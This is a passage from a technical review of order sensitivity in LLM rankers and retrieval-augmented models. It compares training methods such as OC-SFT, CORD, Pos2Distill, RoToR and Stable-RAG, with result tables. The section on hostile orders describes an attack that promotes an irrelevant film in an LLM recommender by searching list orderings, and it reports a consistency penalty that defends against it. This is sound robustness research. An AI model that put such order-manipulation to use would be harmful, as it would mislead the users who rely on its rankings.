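With squared error, the loss for permutation augmentation includes the same variance term. For one candidate, two orders and a shared target y,

½(s₁ − y)² + ½(s₂ − y)² = (s̄ − y)² + ¼(s₁ − s₂)²

The last term is the variance. In the example, augmentation has a loss of 0.0444, of which 0.0362 comes from the error of the average scores and 0.0082 from the variance.

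OC-SFT puts more weight on that variance. Averaged over which of the two orders has the anchor, its loss is

(s̄ − y)² + (1 + λ) · ¼(s₁ − s₂)²

With λ = 5, disagreement between the orders counts six times as much as it does under augmentation. Comparing the two methods therefore largely tests how heavily training should weight disagreement. This close correspondence holds for squared error but not for the log-probability losses used for choosing an answer.

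There is a theoretical reason to expect the heavier weight to help. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) analysed linear regression with altered copies of the training inputs. Requiring each input and its altered copies to produce the same output gave an expected error of (d − d_aug)σ²/n, where d is the number of input dimensions, d_aug is the number the alterations affect, σ² is the label noise, and n is the number of original examples. Augmentation alone on the same data gave (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/n, where d′ is between 0 and d_aug.

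The strict requirement excludes every solution that depends on the altered dimensions. Augmentation only raises the training loss of such solutions, so label noise can still lead the model to them. The result assumes an infinite λ and alterations that never change the correct output. Yang and colleagues show that λ must stay finite if the alterations do change it. Their theorem concerns prediction error, but OC-SFT's main gains were in stability.

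### An index of instability

To measure stability, Frohmann and colleagues shuffle each query's candidates ten times, rank them by score each time, and compare every pair of rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the number of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Their index is

τ-PSI = (1 − mean τ)/2

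This measure is 0 if all the rankings agree, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if two rankings are exact opposites. When there are no ties, it equals the average share of candidate pairs that swap places between two shuffles. It is 0 in the two-passage example even though the kept set changed, so it can't replace a measure of the decisions.

τ-PSI takes its name from an older Position Sensitivity Index for search systems. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) explains that the older index is a worst-case measure, equal to one minus the ratio of the lowest to the highest quality across positions. τ-PSI is instead an average over random shuffles.

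### Five objectives, one base model

The base model is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and an unmodified copy of it is the teacher. The training data are about 30,000 web search queries with 100 passages each. Frohmann and colleagues compared five objectives, all of which use squared error on the teacher's scores:

- Single-order distillation trains on the teacher's scores from one order.
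- Order-averaged distillation uses the average of the teacher's scores over ten shuffled orders.
- Permutation augmentation shows the model the same shuffled orders as OC-SFT and anchors every one of them to the teacher's score.
- DebiasFirst combines augmentation with weights that correct for position.
- OC-SFT anchors one order and penalises the variance across two.

They tested the models on 18 search collections and trained each version three times. They set the threshold for each collection on half of its queries and measured how much the kept sets overlapped on the other half.

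| Method | nDCG@10 | τ-PSI | Overlap of kept sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 |
| Single-order distillation | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 |
| Order-averaged distillation | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.759 |
| Permutation augmentation | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.760 |
| OC-SFT | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 |

The trained versions are almost equal in ranking quality but differ greatly in stability. OC-SFT lowers τ-PSI by 0.126 compared with single-order distillation. Augmentation provides 0.080 (63 per cent) of that reduction and 58 per cent of the gain in the overlap of kept sets, and OC-SFT adds the rest.

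Augmentation and OC-SFT make the same number of passes through the model, and augmentation gets more teacher supervision because every order has a target. OC-SFT had one advantage as the only method with a weight to tune, but the researchers chose that weight for ranking quality on held-out queries, which did not directly favour stability.

Single-order distillation is less likely to produce stable scores. If the student reads the candidates in the same order as the teacher did, the target includes the teacher's residual for that order, and the student can lower its loss by copying it. Averaging over ten orders removes most of that residual from the labels, but the training still doesn't compare the student's scores across orders.

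Two of the 18 collections are private sets of legal documents, so outside researchers can't reproduce the exact averages. This matters little for the comparison. On the 16 public collections, in one training run, τ-PSI was 0.20 for single-order distillation, 0.12 for augmentation and 0.09 for OC-SFT.

OC-SFT was more stable than order-averaged distillation on all 12 base models, which came from three families and had up to 32 billion parameters. Ranking quality was maintained on average, but it repeatedly fell on the ArguAna collection, which requires the model to find counterarguments instead of supporting passages. Compared with single-order distillation, OC-SFT lowered nDCG@10 on ArguAna from 0.455 to 0.358 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.435 to 0.340 for Gemma-31B, though it raised it from 0.257 to 0.311 for Qwen3-4B.

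### Question answering and response ranking

Frohmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks with different training data. In question answering, the scorer ranks ten passages, and a second model with fixed weights answers the question from the top five. The answer flip rate is how often two shuffles of the passages lead to different answers. In response ranking, the scorer grades several replies to one prompt, and the best and worst replies form a pair that can be used to train another model. The pair flip rate is how often two shuffles of the replies produce different pairs.

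| Method | Question answering: τ-PSI | Answer flip rate | Response ranking: τ-PSI | Pair flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-order distillation | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.333 | 0.869 |
| Order-averaged distillation | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.724 |
| Permutation augmentation | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.223 | 0.707 |
| OC-SFT | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.201 | 0.661 |

OC-SFT is again the most stable on every measure, and ranking quality again varies little. But the "two thirds" figure applies only to search results. Augmentation closes 17 per cent of the τ-PSI gap in question answering and 83 per cent in response ranking.

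The low weight used in response ranking may explain the small extra gain there. With λ = 1, disagreement counted twice as much as under augmentation, compared with four times in question answering and six times on search results. But the tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of candidates per prompt.

More stable scores helped the answering model even when they didn't change which passages it received. On the 45 per cent of questions where the single-order and OC-SFT scorers chose the same five passages, OC-SFT lowered the answer flip rate by 0.061, but accuracy did not change measurably.

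In response ranking, two shuffles of the same list still produce different pairs about two thirds of the time after OC-SFT. In the four collections with a clear right answer, the top response was correct in some orders and wrong in others for 45 per cent of prompts, down from 65 per cent before training. If a system used these pairs as training data, many of its labels would still depend on the order of the list.

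A larger model can still be sensitive to order. GPT-5.4, prompted without fine-tuning, ranked search results slightly better than the OC-SFT model, at 0.468, but its kept sets overlapped by only 0.707. (Some of that variation is not due to order, because GPT-5.4 can give different grades when the same prompt is repeated.) Its answer flip rate was 0.094, lower than OC-SFT's, when a fixed rule broke ties between grades, but 0.200 when tied candidates kept their input order. The tie-breaking rule made a large difference because nearly half of its candidate pairs were tied.

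### The weight, the number of orders and other controls

Frohmann and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 5 and chose 5 for search results, 3 for question answering and 1 for response ranking. Since 5 was the largest value they tried, a higher one might work better on search results. During training they raised λ from zero over the first 500 steps, much as Tarvainen and Valpola did with Mean Teacher.

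Two orders per step were enough. Using as many as eight required up to four times as many passes, but on a subset of five collections, nDCG@10 stayed between 0.4786 and 0.4795 and τ-PSI between 0.067 and 0.077. One pair of random orders already gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, apart from a constant factor that λ can absorb. More orders make the estimate less noisy, but training already averages over many thousands of pairs.

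Two orders are much less informative about a single query. Du tested two 7-billion-parameter models on recommendation lists and compared each query's instability over two orders with its instability over four new ones. The rank correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28. It rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four orders included the original two, but only because the two instability measures then shared data. A pair of orders can therefore work as a training signal even if it doesn't reliably identify unstable queries.

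Results from a Mean Teacher version show that ranking stability alone is not a sufficient test. Its τ-PSI on search results was 0.119, better than augmentation's 0.129, and it closed 71 per cent of the gap to OC-SFT. In question answering, however, its answers exactly matched the reference 2.3 percentage points less often than augmentation's did. The difference in exact-match rate between OC-SFT and single-order distillation was too small to distinguish from zero.

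More general regularisation did not help. Increasing dropout left τ-PSI at 0.208, and a penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs raised it to 0.231. The gain seems to require training on different orders, not just restraining the model's weights or outputs.

OC-SFT needs one teacher pass for each prompt of 20 passages, while order-averaged distillation needs ten, but OC-SFT needs two student passes at every training step. Ten teacher passes are not excessive, since τ-PSI fell from 0.176 with two to 0.161 with five. With 1,000 labelled queries, OC-SFT was more stable than order-averaged distillation with 30,000 on every collection except ArguAna. Combining the methods by training OC-SFT on order-averaged labels lowered Qwen3-4B's τ-PSI from 0.085 to 0.075 in one run, with almost no change in ranking quality.

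### When the candidates change

The list of candidates can also change in practice, for instance when a search engine updates its index. To imitate this, Frohmann and colleagues replaced one of the 100 passages with the search engine's next result, kept the other 99 in order, and compared their rankings before and after. An index similar to τ-PSI was 0.099 for single-order distillation, 0.063 for order-averaged distillation and 0.031 for OC-SFT. The top ten changed for 65 per cent of queries under single-order distillation and 36 per cent under OC-SFT. None of the training objectives included such changes.

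The variation in the untrained model's scores may explain this. A passage's position in its prompt and which of the five prompts it was in accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in its score across shuffles. Most of the rest seems to come from the other passages in the same prompt. OC-SFT removed about 97 per cent of that remaining variation, even though its training shuffles always kept the same 20 passages together.

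This robustness did not fully extend to changes in the passage labels. Replacing the numbers with Roman numerals or random characters also shifted the scores, and neither OC-SFT nor training with varied labels removed the effect. A separate penalty on disagreement between sets of labels reduced it in all six tests. OC-SFT's penalty can help with changes it was not designed for, but each kind of change needs to be tested separately.

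### Averaging over orders when the model is in use

The established alternative, which needs no training, is to score the candidates in several random orders and average the results, as Korikov and colleagues did. Averaging K independent orders divides the variance of the residual by K but multiplies the compute for every query by K.

Frohmann and colleagues compared one pass of OC-SFT with ten averaged passes of the untrained model. OC-SFT had a higher overlap of kept sets (0.835 against 0.707) and a lower answer flip rate (0.125 against 0.157). Averaging had a lower pair flip rate on response ranking (0.636 against 0.661) and ranked search results slightly better (0.465 against 0.459).

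If the averaged model has also been trained, however, averaging over ten orders gives more consistent results than one pass of OC-SFT. The overlap of kept sets was 0.869 for single-order distillation and 0.904 for order-averaged distillation, compared with 0.832 for one pass of OC-SFT. Averaging OC-SFT itself over ten orders raised its overlap to 0.950. Training on consistency therefore saves computation for each query, but a system that can run ten passes still benefits from averaging.

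Scoring each candidate alone is simpler and avoids order sensitivity because the prompt contains only one candidate. On search results, a model trained this way reached 0.466 nDCG@10, statistically indistinguishable from OC-SFT's 0.459. The main advantage of the shared prompt in that case is speed, as it typically takes 1.24 seconds per query, compared with 2.24 for separate scoring. In question answering, the same OC-SFT model gained 0.043 nDCG@10 when it scored ten passages together instead of one at a time, because information in the other passages helped it to judge each one. In response ranking, the effect of scoring candidates together ranged from a gain of 0.096 on mathematics problems to a loss of 0.040 on RM-Bench, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

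### Random orders and hostile ones

These tests use random shuffles, whereas PEARL searches for harmful orders. Across 11 of the base models, nDCG@10 under single-order distillation was 0.461 on average and 0.374 in the worst of the ten shuffles. OC-SFT raised these figures to 0.477 and 0.430, nearly halving the gap between the average and the worst shuffle.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to rank 25 films for a user and tested whether an attacker could promote one irrelevant film by reordering the list. The attacker could not change any text but could try 50 orders and keep the best one. The promotion rate is the share of irrelevant films whose average rank is outside the top five but which reach the top five in at least one order.

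| Training | Promotion rate | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0% | 0.829 |
| Permutation augmentation | 11.7% | 0.849 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.7% | 0.777 |

OC-SFT applies a ranking loss to two orders of the candidates and adds a penalty, the KL divergence between the two score distributions, with λ = 1. The penalty almost stopped the attack, while augmentation had little effect on it. On lists of books, the penalty lowered the promotion rate from 48.0 to 6.7 per cent. Adding instructions to ignore the order left the rate for films between 12 and 13 per cent.

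These results differ from those of Frohmann and colleagues in two ways. Augmentation contributed almost nothing to stability, and the penalty reduced ranking quality, by 0.052 on films and 0.066 on books. The ranking loss may explain why augmentation failed. This loss only compares items with different relevance labels and sets no target for individual scores, so augmentation lacks the variance term it has under squared error. An irrelevant film can then move past other irrelevant films without increasing the loss. The films result comes from a single training run and 300 lists, and 0.7 per cent is only two lists, but the large reductions on the other datasets support the same conclusion.

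Neither study's penalty guarantees the same output for every order. Order-invariant attention can come much closer, but the version Bito, Ren and He (2026) built for recommendations in *One Pass, Any Order* also prevents each candidate's score from depending on the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues searched only random orders, so a more capable attacker might still find an order that works against a model trained with the penalty.

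## Retrieved documents: consistency against the retriever's ranking in CORD

OC-SFT's penalty treats every order of the candidates alike. In RAG, however, the documents usually reach the model in the retriever's order, highest-scoring first. If that order can be trusted, a model that learns to ignore it loses useful information. Lee and colleagues designed CORD, first published in December 2024, to avoid this loss. CORD keeps the consistency penalty but can limit the shuffling to the lower part of the retriever's list.

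### What an order-invariant model gives up

Suppose a retriever returns five documents that give five different answers to a question, and nothing in their text shows which one is right. If the retriever puts the right document first 60 per cent of the time, a model that always answers from the first document is right 60 per cent of the time. An order-invariant model can't use the ranking, and without it each document is equally likely to be right, so the model can't do better than 20 per cent.

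The worse model would score better on measures of stability. The model that follows rank gives different answers to two random orders of the documents 80 per cent of the time. Its worst-case accuracy over all orders is zero, because some orders put a wrong document first. The order-invariant model gives the same answer in every order, so its flip rate is zero, and its worst-case accuracy is 20 per cent.

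In general, an order-invariant model can't use any information about the answer that is in the order but not in the question and the set of documents. Write q for the question, S for the set, π for the order and y for the answer. The best possible accuracy is

- with the order: E [ max_y P(y | q, S, π) ]
- without it: E [ max_y P(y | q, S) ]

The first quantity is never lower than the second, and the two are equal if knowing the order never improves the best guess. For the log-probability loss, the difference between them is the conditional mutual information between y and π, given q and S. In the example, if the right document is equally likely to be in any of the other four positions when it isn't first, the lowest possible loss is 1.23 nats with the order and 1.61 without it. Invariance therefore raises the lowest possible loss by 0.38 nats per question.

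The loss from ignoring the ranking shrinks when the text itself is informative. In the example, the ranking favours the first document over any other by 6 to 1 (60 per cent against 10). If the text favours another document by more than that, that document is the best guess with or without the ranking. The loss may also be smaller in practice than in the example. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) reports that with five or fewer documents, reversing the retriever's order seldom made a significant difference to their usefulness.

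### How training weakens the ranking

Permutation augmentation already reduces a model's reliance on rank. Suppose the model trains on each question once in the retriever's order and once fully shuffled, and can't tell which is which. The right document comes first in 60 per cent of the original prompts and 20 per cent of the shuffled ones, or 40 per cent overall. The task loss is lowest when the model gives the first document a probability of 0.40 and each of the other four 0.15. The odds of the first document against any one of the others are then 2.7:1, down from 6:1 when the model trains on the retriever's order alone.

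A Jensen-Shannon penalty with λ = 10, the weight in CORD, further reduces the model's preference for the first document. A full shuffle puts a different document first four times out of five, and the penalty then increases the loss if the model favours whichever document comes first. The total loss is lowest when the first document has a probability of about 0.26 and each of the others about 0.19, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. The model would still choose the first document if nothing else influenced it, but slightly misleading text elsewhere could now change its answer.

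If the shuffle leaves the first document in place, the penalty no longer pushes the model away from the retriever's ranking. The model can give that document a probability of 0.60 in both orders, incur no penalty and keep odds of 6 to 1. CORD relies on this by shuffling only part of the list.

### How CORD chooses a partner order

For each training question, CORD works as follows:

1. The model processes the question with the documents in the retriever's order, x.
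2. CORD makes two altered orders. One is a full shuffle. The other is a partial shuffle, which keeps the top-ranked documents in place and randomises only the lowest-ranked share, α.
3. It calculates how much probability the model gives the correct answer in each altered order, and keeps the order with the higher probability as the partner, x′.
4. Training lowers the task loss on x and x′, plus the penalty for disagreement between them.

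The loss is

loss = −log p(y\*|x) − log p(y\*|x′) + λ · Σ_t JSD( p_t(x), p_t(x′) )

where p_t is the next-token distribution at position t of the correct answer. Lee and colleagues set λ to 10 and α to 0.5 in all the main experiments.

CORD uses the name "rank distillation" for learning from the retriever's order while removing its noise. The loss has no separate term for this, and the ranking affects training only through the orders that the model sees. CORD also calls the partner a teacher, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so the loss as written moves both outputs towards each other.

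Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 in the retriever's order, 0.3 after the full shuffle and 0.6 after the partial one, with the rest going to a single wrong answer. CORD picks the partial shuffle. The divergence is 0.0055 nats, compared with 0.082 for the full shuffle, so at λ = 10 the penalty is 0.055 instead of 0.82 and pushes the 0.7 down much less. If the retriever had ranked the gold document last and the full shuffle moved it to the front, CORD would probably pick the full shuffle.

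CORD takes the easier of two orders, whereas PEARL searches for the worst, so CORD trains less on the unfavourable orders that determine worst-case accuracy. CORD also needs the correct answer to choose between the two orders, so unlike a plain consistency penalty, it can't use unlabelled prompts. It needs the model's output for three orders of each question, while augmentation with one shuffled copy needs two.

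Partial shuffling still leaves order effects for the penalty to correct. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran tests with five retrieved documents and found that even when the gold document stayed first, answers changed with the order of the other four.

### Which tokens matter

Lee and colleagues found that penalising only the first token of the answer also worked reasonably well. At later tokens, both copies of the prompt already include the same correct beginning of the answer, which leaves fewer plausible continuations. The two distributions therefore tend to converge and add little to the penalty.

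This shortcut suits short answers, but it can fail on longer ones. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked a model which orca was the first in captivity, and moved the gold document through 20 positions. The model correctly answered "Wanda" when the document was in any of the first four positions, and "Moby Doll" from the fifth on. All 20 answers began with the same nine words, "The first orca to be put in captivity was", so a penalty on the first token would have missed the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also found that correcting the one wrong token was enough for the model to continue with the right answer.

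### The score-gap rule

The best share to shuffle may differ between questions. If the retriever provides scores as well as a ranking, CORD can set α for each question by finding the largest drop between neighbouring scores. It keeps the documents above the drop in place and shuffles those below it. If the drop comes after document î of n, then

α = 1 − î/n

For example, scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50 have gaps of 0.04, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.02. The largest gap follows the second document, so α = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The top two documents stay in place and the other three can appear in any order. That allows six orders, including the original, compared with 120 for a full shuffle.

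Under this rule, the partial shuffle always leaves the top document in place, although the full shuffle can still be chosen as the partner. If the scores were 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.40, the largest gap would come just before the last document and α would be 0.2. With only one document to shuffle, the partial shuffle would be identical to the original and its penalty would be zero. The rule also depends on the scale of the scores, since two retrievers with the same ranking can have their largest gaps in different places.

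### Results on four datasets

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3 3B, a small open model, and tested it on four datasets. MS MARCO, their example of a trusted ordering, contains search questions with documents ranked by an industrial search system. HotpotQA questions require more than one document. Natural Questions has factual questions, each with one gold document among many others. The fourth, a synthetic "multi-needle" set built from news text, has many irrelevant passages and no meaningful ranking. Its unanswerable version omits the gold passage, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

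The table combines four sets of results from Lee and colleagues. ROUGE-L is the word-overlap score from the PEARL experiments. The GPT-4 rows show the share of answers that GPT-4 judged correct. GPT-4 also judged the answers to the multi-needle questions sentence by sentence, and the F1 score for these answers combines precision and recall. A dash means Lee and colleagues give no result.

| Dataset and measure | No fine-tuning | Retriever's order only | Permutation augmentation | Full shuffling with penalty | CORD | CORD with score-gap rule |
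|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | 41.34 | 41.81 | 44.52 | 36.87 | 44.74 | – |
| MS MARCO, GPT-4 | 51.94 | 51.94 | 57.28 | – | 57.28 | – |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 42.86 | – | 58.62 | – | 63.55 | – |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 66.50 | – | 83.75 | – | 85.72 | – |
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 52.18 | – | 55.60 | – | 58.55 | – |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4 | 62.46 | – | 63.51 | – | 63.72 | – |
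| Multi-needle, F1 | 56.52 | – | 56.25 | 57.87 | 58.71 | 59.16 |
| Unanswerable, accuracy | 54.82 | – | 95.78 | – | 98.83 | 98.83 |

Full shuffling with the penalty lowered the MS MARCO score from 41.34 to 36.87 but raised the multi-needle score from 56.52 to 57.87. CORD raised both scores, to 44.74 and 58.71. These results fit the argument about trusted orderings, since the ranking was informative on MS MARCO but not on the multi-needle task.

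CORD's selection of partners followed the same pattern. On MS MARCO, it selected the partial shuffle much more often than the full one, while on the multi-needle set the difference was much smaller.

### Where the gains came from

Lee and colleagues label the starting point of this comparison "given order", but its scores are those of the model without fine-tuning. A better baseline for the penalty is permutation augmentation, which scored 44.52 on MS MARCO. Adding the penalty with full shuffling lowered that score by 7.65 points, which left the fine-tuned model 4.47 points below the model without fine-tuning.

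On MS MARCO, the one dataset with a trusted ordering, CORD scored only 0.22 ROUGE-L points higher than the same augmentation baseline, and their GPT-4 scores were identical. CORD avoided the damage that the penalty did with full shuffling, but here it was hardly better than augmentation with no penalty.

The margins are larger elsewhere, at 4.93 points on HotpotQA, 2.95 on Natural Questions and 2.46 on the multi-needle set. Some of the difference may come from matching the expected wording, since the margin fell to 1.97 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on Natural Questions when GPT-4 judged the answers more flexibly. Lee and colleagues also do not say what training data they used for the Natural Questions test, though they do for the other three datasets.

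Surprisingly, augmentation itself scored 2.71 points higher on MS MARCO than fine-tuning on the retriever's order alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that varying the order reduces biases in the retriever or the model, even when the ranking is good. But augmentation also trains on two copies of each question, and they report no run in which ordinary fine-tuning gets the same number of passes.

CORD differs from augmentation in three ways: the penalty, the partial shuffle and the choice of partner. Lee and colleagues did not test partial shuffling without the choice of partner, or the choice of partner without the penalty. They report full shuffling with the penalty on only two datasets, so the gain on HotpotQA could come from any of the three. On the multi-needle set, the penalty with full shuffling accounts for 1.62 of CORD's 2.46 points over augmentation.

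The weight of the penalty, λ, may matter as much as the shuffling. Lee and colleagues kept λ at 10 and left the search for better values to future work. A smaller λ with full shuffling might have avoided much of the damage on MS MARCO, which would make partial shuffling less necessary.

The only evidence for the score-gap rule comes from the multi-needle set, where it raised F1 by 0.45 points and left accuracy on unanswerable questions unchanged. This set is an odd test for a rule meant to protect a good ranking, because it has no retriever ranking. Lee and colleagues created one with a separate reranking model and used it in the role that the full shuffle has on MS MARCO. The average α was 0.8, so the rule kept only about the top fifth of each list in place.

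### Stability that went unmeasured

All the scores in the table measure answer quality. Lee and colleagues do not report a flip rate, accuracy under different orders or worst-case accuracy in the main text or the appendix. CORD's partial shuffles leave the top documents in place, so the method may do little to reduce the model's sensitivity to the position of those documents. Testing the model with the gold document at different positions in the list would show whether this is the case.

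Lee and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. This matters little for the 7.65-point loss on MS MARCO, but a margin of 0.22 or 0.45 could easily be noise. All the results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, and Lee and colleagues leave other models to future work.

No one seems to have published an independent rerun of CORD, so the closest evidence comes from related methods. In *RoToR* (2025), Yoon, Ahn and colleagues cite CORD as a training-based alternative but don't test it, although two of them also worked on CORD. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Stable-RAG with several other training methods, but not with CORD.

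### How often the gold document must come first

Pos2Distill (Wang et al., 2025) uses one document order as the teacher for the others. A frozen copy of the model answers with the gold document first, where the model usually performs best. The model is then trained with the gold document in other positions to match the frozen copy's next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence. This requires knowing which document is gold, whereas CORD needs only the correct answer.

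Wang and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-7B with 20 documents and found a drawback like the one in CORD's MS MARCO result. With the KL term alone, average accuracy over five positions of the gold document rose from 61.2 to 65.1 per cent, but accuracy with the gold document first fell from 73.6 to 61.7. The frozen copy gives good answers when the gold document is first, but this version never trains the model on prompts with that ordering. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's attention shifts away from the front once it learns that the answer could be anywhere. When they gave more weight to difficult positions and added an anchoring loss to preserve the original performance at the front, accuracy with the gold document first recovered to 69.9 and the average rose to 68.4.

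RoToR makes a model order-invariant without training by sorting the documents by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and renumbering their positions inside the model. Yoon and colleagues also tried sorting by relevance with a small reranking model. They tested both versions on Qwen1.5-7B with 20 documents, so their results can be compared with those for Pos2Distill. In the table, "elsewhere" is the average over the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th positions.

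| Method | Gold document first | Elsewhere | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, RoToR tests | 72.5 | 57.2 | – |
| RoToR, alphabetical | 62.6 | 62.8 | 36% |
| RoToR, sorted by relevance | 65.2 | 65.1 | 52% |
| Ordinary model, Pos2Distill tests | 73.6 | 58.1 | – |
| Pos2Distill, KL term alone | 61.7 | 66.0 | 40% |
| Pos2Distill, complete | 69.9 | 68.0 | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the gold document comes first in a share q of prompts and is otherwise equally likely to be in each of the other four positions, the ordinary model's accuracy in the RoToR tests is 72.5q + 57.2(1 − q). Alphabetical RoToR's accuracy is 62.6q + 62.8(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.36, so the ordinary model is more accurate when the retriever puts the gold document first in more than 36 per cent of prompts. For the complete version of Pos2Distill, the threshold is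 73 per cent.

At the 60 per cent in the earlier example, the ordinary model would therefore do better than either version of RoToR but not better than the complete Pos2Distill. This is only a rough guide, because a real retriever that doesn't rank the gold document first is more likely to put it second than twentieth. Pos2Distill also trains on similar questions, while RoToR needs no training. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's average in the same tests only from 61.2 to 62.2, so practice on the task probably explains little of Pos2Distill's gain.

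How much accuracy an order-invariant design loses also depends on how much the model benefited from the order. Llama-3.1-8B was only slightly more accurate at the first position (54.8 per cent) than elsewhere (51.0 to 52.8 per cent). Alphabetical RoToR raised its accuracy to at least 59.6 per cent in every position, including the first.

Pos2Distill's benefit was smaller with real rankings and short lists. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the top five documents from two retrievers. Averaged over three datasets, the share of responses containing the correct answer rose from 45.7 to 47.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1 to 48.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

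### Rerankers that ignore the order they receive

A reranker is meant to improve on the retriever's order, so it should lose less by ignoring that order. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* with DebiasFirst, one of the baselines in the OC-SFT experiments. DebiasFirst rotates each passage through different parts of the training list and gives more weight to rare combinations of input position and correct rank. The table shows nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100), averaged over ten search collections.

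| Training | Retriever's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random augmentation | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Training against order sensitivity improved the average even when the test lists were in the retriever's own order. One possible reason is that the training lists, from MS MARCO, have relevant passages near the top more often than lists from other retrievers or collections do. A model that learns this pattern would give too much weight to the top passages in those other lists.

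The averages don't show some cases where DebiasFirst did worse than other methods. On MS MARCO itself, in the retriever's order, it scored 43.7, compared with 44.5 for random augmentation. When Qiao and colleagues moved the relevant passage through the list, DebiasFirst did worse than two of the three other methods at each of the first four positions, and better further down. Pos2Distill showed the same trade-off, with a larger loss at the front.

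### Giving the model the scores directly

The five-document example assumes that only position shows how the retriever ranked the documents. If each document came with its retrieval score attached, the score would move with the document when the order changed. An order-invariant model could then pick the highest-scoring document and be right 60 per cent of the time. Invariance does not reduce accuracy if the order contains no information beyond the scores.

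RoToR's relevance-sorted version recovers some of the information in the retriever's ranking by recalculating relevance from the text, which is why it does better than alphabetical sorting in the table above. It can't recover information that the retriever gets from other sources, such as which results users clicked on.

*OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes the retriever's scores to the model. It divides each document's score by the highest score in the list and multiplies the attention logits for that document's tokens by the result. The question and the instructions get a score of 1. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to use the altered attention.

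With the scores available, training on shuffled documents gave better results than training on documents in the retriever's order for all five question-answering datasets. The F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 35.4 to 37.4 on Natural Questions, from 20.1 to 24.6 on PopQA and from 20.3 to 28.4 on HotpotQA. These figures match the paper's tests with noisy retrieval, in which less relevant documents replaced the lower half of each list of ten.

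Mo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without the scores, so their results don't show that the scores made shuffling safe. Reversing the retriever's order during training also gave better results than keeping it, which suggests the original order suited this model poorly anyway. *ReFilter* (2026) also changes how much weight the model gives to each retrieved token, and reports that shuffling the documents lowered its accuracy less than it lowered standard RAG's. Neither study adds a consistency penalty. Combining such a penalty with retrieval scores would show whether a model can keep the information in a trusted ordering and become stable under full shuffles, without having to hold the top documents in place the way CORD does.

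## How much a retriever's order is worth

CORD protects the top of the retriever's list on the assumption that its order is useful. An order can help because it carries information, as in the earlier five-document example, or because it puts the gold document in the position the model uses best. A model trained to ignore order is worse off only for losing the information, since it no longer needs the gold document in a favourable position. Measuring the value of an order therefore requires finding out which effect is responsible.

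### All 120 orders of five documents

Zhang and colleagues measured order sensitivity in RAG while developing Stable-RAG, a training method that runs a model on all 120 orders of five retrieved documents. For one test they took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, fixed the gold document at one position and rearranged the other four. With the gold document first, reordering the rest led Llama-3-8B to a wrong answer in 50.8 per cent of cases. The rate was 71.4 per cent with it second and 84.4 per cent with it last. The prompts were under 1,000 tokens long, so their length can't be the cause.

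The definition of this rate does not specify whether it counts orders or questions. It is probably the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one order, because if most orders led to wrong answers, shuffling would lower accuracy by far more than the few points the same study reports. If the rate does count questions this way, it is closer to one minus worst-case accuracy than to a flip rate, and it may include questions that the model gets wrong in every order.

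### From clusters to preference pairs

Stable-RAG turns these disagreements into training data:

1. The model processes a question with its documents in all 120 orders. Stable-RAG saves the final layer's representation of the last prompt token, just before the answer begins.
2. Spectral clustering sorts the 120 vectors into groups. It treats the vectors as points in a graph, with links of strength exp(−(1 − cos)/w), where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and w sets how quickly the links weaken. The number of groups depends on the data, with a minimum of two.
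3. In each group, the model writes out an answer only for the vector nearest the centre. Three groups need three answers instead of 120.
4. Stable-RAG compares these answers with the correct one and forms a pair, as in the table below.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair over the rejected one.

| Answers across the groups | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
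|---|---|---|
| All correct | none (no training) | none |
| Some correct | most frequent correct answer | most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, documents contain the answer | correct answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, documents lack the answer | "I don't know" | most frequent wrong answer |

For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the DPO loss is

loss = −log S( β · [ log( p(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( p(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x) ) ] )

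Here x is the question with its documents in one order, p_ref is a frozen copy of the original model, S is the logistic function and β is 0.4. No term compares the outputs for two orders, so this is not a consistency penalty. Any agreement between orders has to come from giving them the same preferred answer, much as in permutation augmentation. Like PEARL, the method needs the correct answers and can correct the model's answer to a question it gets wrong in every order.

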